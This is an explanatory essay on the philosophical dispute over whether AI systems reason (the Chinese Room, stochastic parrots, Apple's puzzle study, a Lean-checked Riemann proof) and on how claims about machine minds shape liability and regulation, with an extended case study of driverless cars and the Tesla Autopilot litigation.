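# How disputes over whether AI really reasons shape liability and regulation

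## The dispute over machine reasoning and why law takes an interest

The dispute over machine reasoning is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems work problems out or only reproduce patterns in the work of people who did. Philosophers started it, and linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have since joined in. Versions of it appear in statutes, regulators' guidance, technical standards and court cases, where the answer can determine whether a company must test its software before selling it, or who pays when the software hurts someone.

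Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these models on a large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). Since 2024 companies have also offered "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Engineers also train these models by trial and error, giving higher scores to answers that a program can confirm, for example in mathematics. Hardly anyone disputes this description, but people disagree about whether the process counts as reasoning.

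### A room and a parrot

In the Chinese Room thought experiment from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. Searle knows no Chinese and sees the characters as "just so many meaningless squiggles", but the rules let him match them to other characters by shape alone. People outside pass in questions, Searle looks up which characters to send back, and the answers read like a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program only does what he does in the room, so it does not understand either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future".

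The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. According to the best known, the systems reply, the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle answered that someone could memorise the rules, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. The robot reply adds cameras and limbs to the program so that its symbols connect to things in the world. According to the other minds reply, people attribute understanding to one another based only on behaviour, and have no good reason to hold a machine to a stricter test. Philosophers have not settled the matter in more than forty years. For a lawyer, though, the important point is that Searle concedes from the start that the room's answers are good, so accepting his argument doesn't help determine whether a given machine's answers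 will be right.

The other famous image, the stochastic parrot, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper was about whether language models had grown too big, and it recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs first, and curating and documenting training data instead of taking in everything on the web. The image describes a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. It builds on an earlier argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which the survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. They argue that meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, so a system trained only on words has no access to it.

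People often cite the Chinese room and the stochastic parrot together, but only the parrot argument includes a practical warning. If a system produces fluent text without understanding it, some of that text will be false, and readers will trust it anyway.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested part of the dispute. The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests, whose questions may have leaked into training data, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one; with n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their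 own is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. A simulator checked each move. The team ran 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Past a certain puzzle size, both kinds solved none, and near that point the reasoning models wrote less, though they had plenty of budget left. Models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the solution algorithm and they only had to follow it. The failures did not track the length of the task either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed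 a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had rarely encountered larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web has few examples of them.

A rebuttal appeared the same month, with most of the writing credited to an AI model, Claude Opus. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and that Apple's scoring had counted those impossible puzzles as failures. The objection is right, and a re-test, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), gives the same limit of five pairs. But the three-pair puzzle that Claude failed can be solved in 11 moves, so the objection does not apply to that result.

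Lawsen also objects that long answers don't fit the token budget. At roughly ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi answer exceeds 64,000 tokens at around 12 or 13 disks. But models began failing at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this gap and proposes that the models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, citing an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits to running too few trials to support a statistical conclusion. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weaker evidence of reasoning than carrying out the moves would be.

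The paper still shows that models of early 2025 could not be trusted with a long routine procedure, even when given the instructions, and anyone overseeing a drug-dosing program would want to know that. Concluding that "these models do not think" requires the further premise that thinking is all or nothing, so that any marked shortfall against humans proves its absence. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this premise. Few people would apply it to a person who lost track of the disks. Apple's conclusion was also narrower than the paper's title. It denied the models "generalizable" reasoning beyond certain levels of difficulty, and the researchers acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning and that they could not see inside most of the models.

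### After the Riemann hypothesis

Those models are now long out of date. Many mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the most important open problem in mathematics. In August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett 2026) reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a proof found with Claude's help. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) says that is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

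The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how volunteers established this. The theorem uses a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, taken from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then went through the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The volunteers did all this without having to look inside Claude or decide whether it reasons.

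The reactions show that the result settled little. Aaronson (2026) titled a piece *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke at the sceptics' expense, then had to explain the joke to offended readers. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports Bender's position that these systems do not reason and only put information together by probability.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of the AI industry, took a different line. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then argues about how far it reaches. Alpöge guided the work for months. The pair leaned on Lean and on Mathlib, which took many people years to build, and fields such as medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer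 that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and changed little outside chess. (Marcus also calls the proof inelegant at 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since said that the figure was a joke and the true length is about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which does not make it elegant.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, drew the opposite lesson from much the same facts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that the methods work where someone can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked that way. A regulator could investigate that question without doing any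 philosophy.

Other critics accept that Claude's output passes the check but deny that this is enough. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof has to give human beings insight, and that 17 million lines of code do not. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it. It also doubted that any mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, which the Lean communities answered within hours. Its main demand is political. It calls programs that can do this "instruments of power" and wants democratic oversight of the companies that own them. This demand would be just as strong if the programs understood nothing, because it rests on what they can do.

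Philosophers have moved towards positions in the middle. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably do it by association alone, with one idea leading to the next without any weighing of reasons. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information, which a system can have purely as a behaviour. On this view, a model that imitates the steps of a person thinking aloud, tests them and corrects its own mistakes is reasoning, though without understanding and in a brittle way. They think the parrot image fitted earlier models but should now be dropped. The *Anthropomorphism* survey includes opposing views. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, for example, call current systems "decoys" because researchers who treat them as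 models of the mind risk mistaking success on particular tasks for humanlike thought.

### Performance, process and understanding

Many of these people are answering different questions. One is about performance, meaning whether the system does the task, how often, and on what range of cases. Testing can answer that question, and the Lean checks are an unusually clear example.

Another concerns process, meaning the steps that lead from input to output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of possible conversations. The table would be too large to build, but the machine would sound exactly like a person without working anything out. Good answers therefore do not prove that a good process produced them. Process matters because it helps to predict performance on cases that nobody has tested. A system that has memorised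 solutions will fail on problems it has not memorised, which the Apple team suspected had happened with River Crossing.

How a model reaches an answer is also hard to observe, and the steps that a reasoning model writes out are weaker evidence of this process than they look. Kempt and Lavie cite experiments in which the model reached the same result when meaningless filler replaced the written steps. A model's written steps are themselves output, and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

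Searle raises another question, whether the system understands anything or is conscious. Understanding and consciousness are separate, and neither has an agreed test. People can combine answers to these questions in almost any way. Searle grants the performance but denies the understanding, Kempt and Lavie grant the reasoning but deny the understanding, and Marcus mostly disputes how far the performance extends. "It doesn't really reason" could express any of these positions, and the difference matters in a courtroom or a legislature.

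### The law that these claims touch

Courts cannot directly observe what people knew or meant, so they infer it from what those people said and did. Much of liability law does not depend on mental states at all.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The injured party has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. The standard is external, so a defendant who tried hard but fell below it still loses. Software cannot be a defendant, so the dispute is normally over whether a developer built the system carefully or a professional was careful in relying on it. How the system works matters because it affects what harm the defendant could have foreseen. For example, a developer who knows that a model loses its place in long procedures will find it hard to argue that a resulting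 accident was unforeseeable.

Product liability makes a maker or seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The defect may be an error in making a particular item, a flaw in the design of the whole line, or a missing warning. In design cases, many American courts require the injured party to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the product's inner workings part of the evidence.

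Some kinds of liability require a state of mind. Fraud requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and many crimes require intent. When software produces the false statement, there may be no such person, and the chatbot lawsuits test how the law treats an agent that has no intentions.

Unlike these general doctrines, a statute applies only to what its definitions cover. If an Act regulates "AI systems", it imposes no duties for software outside that definition, however much harm the software does, although a victim can still sue in negligence. Companies can save a great deal of money if their product falls outside the definition, so they have a reason to redesign it or to argue that it "only does statistics".

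Comparing a chatbot to a parrot can lead to stricter or looser regulation, and it is hard to predict which. In *The Dark Side of ChatGPT*, Li (2023) used the comparison to argue for stricter rules. The EU's AI Act was then still a proposal, and one option was to treat chatbots as limited-risk systems whose makers need only disclose that an AI wrote the answer. Li thought this inadequate for a program that recombines its training data with no regard for truth. Li argued that models should prompt users to verify answers, and should refuse sensitive medical or legal questions and point to traceable sources. Kempt and Lavie fear that people who picture a parrot will underestimate the system and see less need to regulate it.

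Both effects are plausible, and neither paper measures them. Li's case also depends little on the parrot metaphor. Its evidence is that ChatGPT produced convincing reading lists of nonexistent works. Its best argument is that users check less as accuracy improves, so the remaining errors do more damage. Someone who believed that ChatGPT reasons, but badly, could support the same proposals.

### Rules about mechanism and rules about behaviour

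A *mechanism-based rule* applies depending on how a system is built or works inside, including its technique, its training, or whether it "reasons". The final AI Act, for example, covers only software that can infer. A *behaviour-based rule* applies depending on what a system does, can do or causes, regardless of how it works. US employment law has long had such a rule. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer whose hiring test screens out a disproportionate share of one racial group must show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. The same rule covers written exams, strength tests and software.

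Rules about how a product works and rules about its effects can both be strict or lax. The first kind is useful because a developer can usually tell how a product works before selling it, while the second also covers techniques that no legislator had heard of.

Deciding whether a rule covers something is separate from judging whether it complies. A lift falls under safety law because it carries people. An inspector who finds frayed cables will fail the lift, but the state of the cables has no bearing on whether lift law applies. *Inspection evidence* about AI, which comes from examining a system's insides rather than testing its outputs, can work in the same way. After a crash, investigators may want to read a driverless car's software line by line, but the car was subject to the rules of the road all along. So a person can believe that a system's internal mechanism shouldn't decide whether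 it is regulated and still want regulators to look inside far more often than they do. The case for looking is strongest where no equivalent of the proof checker Lean exists to check the answer, as in medicine and lending.

The cases come from seven areas of law, from driverless cars to AI agents. In each area, somebody made a claim about what goes on inside a machine, and a legal result depended on it. The questions are who relied on the claim, whether it brought a system under oversight or removed one from it, and whether rules based on how a system works end up weakening oversight of the most capable systems.

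## Driverless cars: treating software as a driver

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, who would be the driver of a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Many of NHTSA's standards for new cars require a control or warning light to be within the driver's reach or sight. Federal regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Nobody in Google's car would fit that definition, so Google could not work out how to certify that the car met the standards.

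Google suggested several ways to read "driver" for such a car. NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless and ignore the provisions that used it, or it could treat the self-driving system as the driver. For rules about where to place equipment, it could also treat the front left seat as the driver's seat, even if the person in it had no way to drive. In a reply the following February, NHTSA (2016) chose the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

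NHTSA based its reading on behaviour, counting the system as the driver because it would do the steering and braking. Google had described the system as an AI "driver" that perceives its surroundings and responds to them. NHTSA repeated this description without asking whether a computer can really perceive anything.

This interpretation solved only some of Google's problems. The federal brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver for this purpose too, but noted that it had no hands or feet. Without a pedal, Google's car could violate the standard even if it stopped as quickly as required. Headlamps raised the same problem, since the driver must be able to switch beams with "a simple movement of the driver's hand or foot".

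NHTSA agreed that warning lights could be "visible" to the software instead of to a person, but it had no way to test for this. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency checks them by testing, so it cannot enforce a requirement that it has no test for. NHTSA told Google to apply for exemptions or wait for new rules, and limited the interpretation to the design Google had described. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, who called the interpretation significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards.

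The agency was interpreting equipment standards, so it did not decide who pays after a crash. In the United States that is mostly a matter for state law.

### Levels that the maker assigns

Google's car was an easy case because nobody inside could drive it. In most cars with automated features, a person sits at the wheel and shares the driving. Lawmakers in many countries describe how the driving is shared using a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, known by its document number, J3016. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. It also covers who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, such as motorways in good weather. Engineers call those conditions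 the operational design domain.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its design domain | Need not watch, but must take over when asked |
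| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and brings the car to safety if something fails | Can be a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive | Can be a passenger |

SAE International states that makers assign the levels and that nobody measures them. No set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the level records what the maker designed the feature to do. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle even while an employee sits in it and corrects its mistakes.

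Suppose a second car runs the same software as this prototype, but its maker sells the software as a Level 2 feature and tells the owner to keep watching the road. Both cars steer, brake and stop at traffic lights, and in both a person is ready to grab the wheel. An observer who recorded every movement could not tell which car was which.

In 2020 California required companies testing cars at Level 3 or above on public roads to hold a permit, report crashes, and file yearly figures on how often the test driver had to take over. Late that year Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its new feature for city streets was Level 2. The customers trying it out therefore fell outside the testing programme, although they were doing much the same job as test drivers without being trained or paid.

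SAE International can fairly reply that it never meant to draw this line. Its document sets no requirements, and SAE warns readers not to treat a level as a measure of safety. Design intent is also useful to know, because a company that expects nobody to be watching has to build backups for failed brakes or a failed computer, and a week of uneventful driving won't show whether it did. Problems arise when a legislature attaches duties to a level and lets the company choose that level.

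J3016 therefore fits neither of the two kinds of rule very well. A system's level depends on who its maker plans to have watching, which can't be determined from the software's technique or its behaviour on the road. SAE International takes a side in the dispute over machine minds, though its position has no practical effect. It rejects the word "autonomous" because even the most advanced systems only run algorithms and obey their users, rather than govern themselves.

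### Autopilot in court

Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead, is a Level 2 feature. According to a chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022), you are driving when you use such a feature, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Tesla has argued much the same after crashes, saying that the human was driving and was therefore to blame. For years, courts dismissed many such cases and Tesla settled others before trial, according to Fortune (2025).

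The exception began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed.

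Angulo and the Benavides estate sued for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims proceed. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the plaintiffs argued that the design was defective partly because drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla had not designed it to work, including the two-lane street where McGee crashed. J3016 requires Level 3 and 4 features to prevent use outside their design domain, but it does not require this of Level 2 features. Bloom held that a reasonable jury could still find the missing restriction to be a defect. The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" gave drivers a false idea of what the car could do.

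In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla. It put 33% of the responsibility on the company, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. The jurors valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of this was for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

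The verdict helps Tesla's own customers less than its size suggests. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. If McGee had sued and a jury had divided the blame the same way, he would have recovered nothing in most states, because they bar recovery by anyone mainly responsible for a crash. Arguing that the human is the driver therefore still protects Tesla in the most common kind of case. The argument failed here because the people suing had been standing by the road.

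After the trial, Tesla argued that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence, that the car had no defect, that McGee alone caused the crash and that the company had no duty to warn. Bloom rejected these arguments in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, 凤凰网 reports. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

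Drivers and their families have had more success suing over what Tesla told them. In a California case over a Model S that hit a fire engine in 2023, killing the driver, Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let claims of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. Tesla settled in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Class actions have proved harder. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring them.

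California's DMV, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers as well as drivers, challenged the names Tesla gave its driving software. Tesla's website had stated that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that when the advertisements ran and still could not in December 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). An administrative judge held that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and wrote that the naming followed a "long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

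The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV softened this, giving the company 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other disputed name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it now dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company would avoid a suspension. Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling and regain the right to use both names, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

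Tesla told regulators that its software was an aid for a human driver, which kept it outside the rules on testing automated cars, but presented the same software to buyers as close to a chauffeur. Regulators and juries eventually penalized Tesla for the discrepancy, but that took six years in Florida and more than four in California.

### The computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, ask state legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". If the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, and someone got hurt as a result, the victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The computer driver is a legal fiction that owns nothing and pays no damages. It lets courts apply the same standard to software that they apply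 to human drivers. The title borrows Alan Turing's name for a test that judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's, and the proposal likewise judges software by how it drives, regardless of what goes on inside it.

Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, turn the idea into draft statutory language. Their draft requires the software to match or exceed the care that people would expect of an "attentive and unimpaired" human driver in similar circumstances. This wording rules out the average driver as a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted.

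The proposal to treat software as a driver also keeps the existing division of authority in the United States, where the federal government regulates vehicles as equipment and the states license drivers and decide who is at fault. When equipment does the driving, responsibility for liability could shift to the federal government by default, but calling the software a driver leaves it with the states.

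Driving shared between a person and a computer needs more rules. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) divides it into four operating modes. In *conventional* mode, a person drives. In *supervisory* mode, the computer drives while a person watches and corrects it. In *autonomous* mode, nobody has to watch. *Testing* mode is for systems that are still being developed and are driven on public roads. The rules determine whether the computer or the human had the main responsibility for avoiding harm at each moment.

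Fault is hardest to assign when the computer hands control back to a human. Someone who has been reading for twenty minutes needs time to look up, work out what is happening and react. Widen and Koopman would have the statute set a period after the handover during which the human cannot be at fault "as a matter of law", so that no jury could assign them a share of the blame. Without it, a manufacturer could have the software hand over control a second before impact and then point out that a person was in control. Any fixed period will be too short for some people and too long for others, but it gives engineers a number to design for, which a jury's sense of what was reasonable does not.

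A car labeled Level 2 would still fall under this scheme. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define a computer driver as a computer that controls a vehicle's steering and other motion on public roads, whether or not a human is monitoring it. By that definition, Autopilot was driving in supervisory mode in Key Largo. A jury could have compared its driving with McGee's, though his foot on the accelerator would still have counted heavily against him.

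### One crash under two rules

In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi drives past a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing, then hits a nine-year-old who is crossing the road.

Under product liability, the child's family has to identify a defect. A manufacturing defect is unlikely, because the software was the same in every taxi and ran as its developers wrote it. Claiming a missing warning wouldn't help either, since the child never saw a manual. The family would therefore have to claim that the design was defective. To show that a safer design was feasible, they might argue that the developer should have trained the system on more images of school buses, or made it stop for any flashing red light. They would then have to show that the change would have prevented this crash without causing worse ones elsewhere, for example by making taxis brake suddenly on fast roads.

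To do this they need expert witnesses, and the experts need sensor logs, software versions and training records, which belong to the company. If a neural network failed to detect the bus, even the engineers may not know why. The company will also try to have the experts excluded. Tesla argued unreliable expert evidence as the first ground in its post-trial motion. The family does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but such a case can cost more than the damages for a modest injury.

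Under the computer-driver rule, the family has to prove that the computer was driving, that an attentive and unimpaired person would have stopped, and that the failure caused the child's injuries. The taxi's camera footage and the state's traffic code might be enough. As with a human driver, nobody has to explain why the software missed the bus. The company can argue, as any driver could, that the child ran out carelessly, but it has to pay damages if it loses.

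A victim's lawyer would want to keep both claims, because a change in the facts can make the design claim stronger than the negligence claim. Suppose there is no bus, the road is unlit, and the child steps out from behind a van, too late for any human to react. The taxi's sensors could have detected the child in time, but the developer had set the software to ignore faint signals. The negligence claim probably fails, because an attentive human would have hit the child too. The design claim might succeed, because a safer setting was available.

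### Abbott's reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott had already proposed judging software by its conduct, but for nearly the opposite reason. He worried that the law was too strict about machines. The victim of a crash has to prove negligence if a person caused it, but if a machine did, its supplier faces strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. Abbott argued that this makes automation more expensive than human labour even where automation would save lives. He therefore proposed that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the computer did rather than how its makers designed it, and the supplier would still pay any damages.

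The proposal covers machines that control how they carry out a task, "regardless of their programming". Abbott compares them to independent contractors, whose clients tell them what to do but not how to do it. SAE International refuses to call a car autonomous because it follows algorithms, while Abbott calls it autonomous because the passenger doesn't choose the route or the speed. They agree about how the car works, so they disagree only about the word "autonomous".

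Abbott's test is similar to Widen and Koopman's, but they disagree about whom the present law favours. Abbott thinks strict liability makes manufacturers pay too much, while Widen and Koopman fear that the complexity of shared driving will shield manufacturers from people with good claims. Both can be right about different crashes. Even under strict liability, the victim in a design case has to prove the defect, which was the expensive part in the school bus example. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also become the leading American operator under the existing rules, which makes it harder to believe that those rules were the main obstacle to driverless cars.

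Abbott's condition is also hard to meet. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles driven. If a new fleet is no safer than this, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a death is about e^(−*m*/74), which falls below 5% when *m* reaches about 222. So even a fleet with no deaths must drive about 222 million miles before luck becomes an implausible explanation, and one death raises that figure. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. Waymo has since passed 100 million without a human driver. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so evidence about them arrives sooner, but it may not predict deaths. Every software update also raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

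Once machines are clearly safer and practical for people to use, Abbott would reverse the comparison and have courts judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A person who did their best could then still be liable. People would remain free to drive, at their own financial risk. Later, courts would compare computers with other computers.

### Failures that no human would make

Koopman and Widen themselves point out that judging software by the standard of a human driver can miss failures that human drivers do not have. Human drivers mostly fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons. A fleet runs the same software in every car, so a bad update, an overloaded phone network or a power cut can affect hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets across the city. A careful person might well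 hesitate at a dark junction, so a court judging each car separately could find no negligence anywhere, even though the harm came from so many cars hesitating at once.

Comparing averages has the same weakness. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Almost nobody would accept this, though the cars would be safer than human drivers on average. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking, which saves lives, together with a self-driving feature that causes some deaths. The car is still safer than the average car on the road, which is older and has no such brakes, so the comparison doesn't reveal the harm from the feature. This may already have happened. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature crashed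 an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

Part of the objection fails against a negligence rule. Software can make mistakes that would seem bizarre in a person, but these are usually easy to call negligent. For example, Waymo cars have driven through construction zones at speed, and a court would not need an expert to know that an attentive driver slows down there.

Koopman and Widen argue that being safer than a human should be one requirement among several. Automated cars should also avoid driving negligently in the particular case, avoid shifting risk onto groups such as pedestrians or children, and follow the industry's engineering standards. Inspection evidence is relevant to those standards because a regulator who wants to know whether a faulty update could reach every car overnight has to look at how the company tests and releases its software. Abbott's eventual comparison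 between machines would also help, but only if the machines don't all share the same flaw.

So the objection is a good reason not to make comparison with a human driver the only rule, but a weaker reason to keep that comparison out of liability law, where a court has to decide whether the driving that injured one particular person was good enough.

### New rules in Britain, the United States and China

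Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. Like Widen and Koopman's attentive driver, the careful and competent driver is well above average. The Act followed a 2022 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Koopman and Widen note that the report also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

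The British scheme relies less on the maker's intentions than J3016 does. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel without a human monitoring it and if it can do so safely and legally. A government authority decides whether it passes. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and this immunity lasts for a transition period after a request to take over. The Act also lets the government restrict marketing terms that could mislead drivers into thinking a car drives itself.

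Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates anyone injured by an insured automated car that was driving itself, so victims do not have to compare the software with a human driver. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The comparison with a human matters earlier, when the government decides which cars to allow on the road. That decision depends heavily on the safety principles, which have been slow to arrive. The Department for Transport called for evidence on them in June 2025, as part of a plan to bring the whole Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into force in the second half of 2027.

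American regulators are trying to replace the general standard with specific tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans in July 2026 for rules on how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle should have and how to measure them, and it hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan follows complaints that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews, as well as trouble with construction zones that led Waymo to recall thousands of vehicles and stop using freeways.

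Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A standard like "careful and competent" cannot provide that certainty, but a list of tests covers only the situations its writers thought of, and a company can tune its software to pass the tests.

In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. More than ten years earlier, it had told Google that only a new rule could remove the requirement. The proposal would keep the requirements for how well the car stops. It would help Tesla, which plans to sell a robotaxi, the Cybercab, without a steering wheel or pedals.

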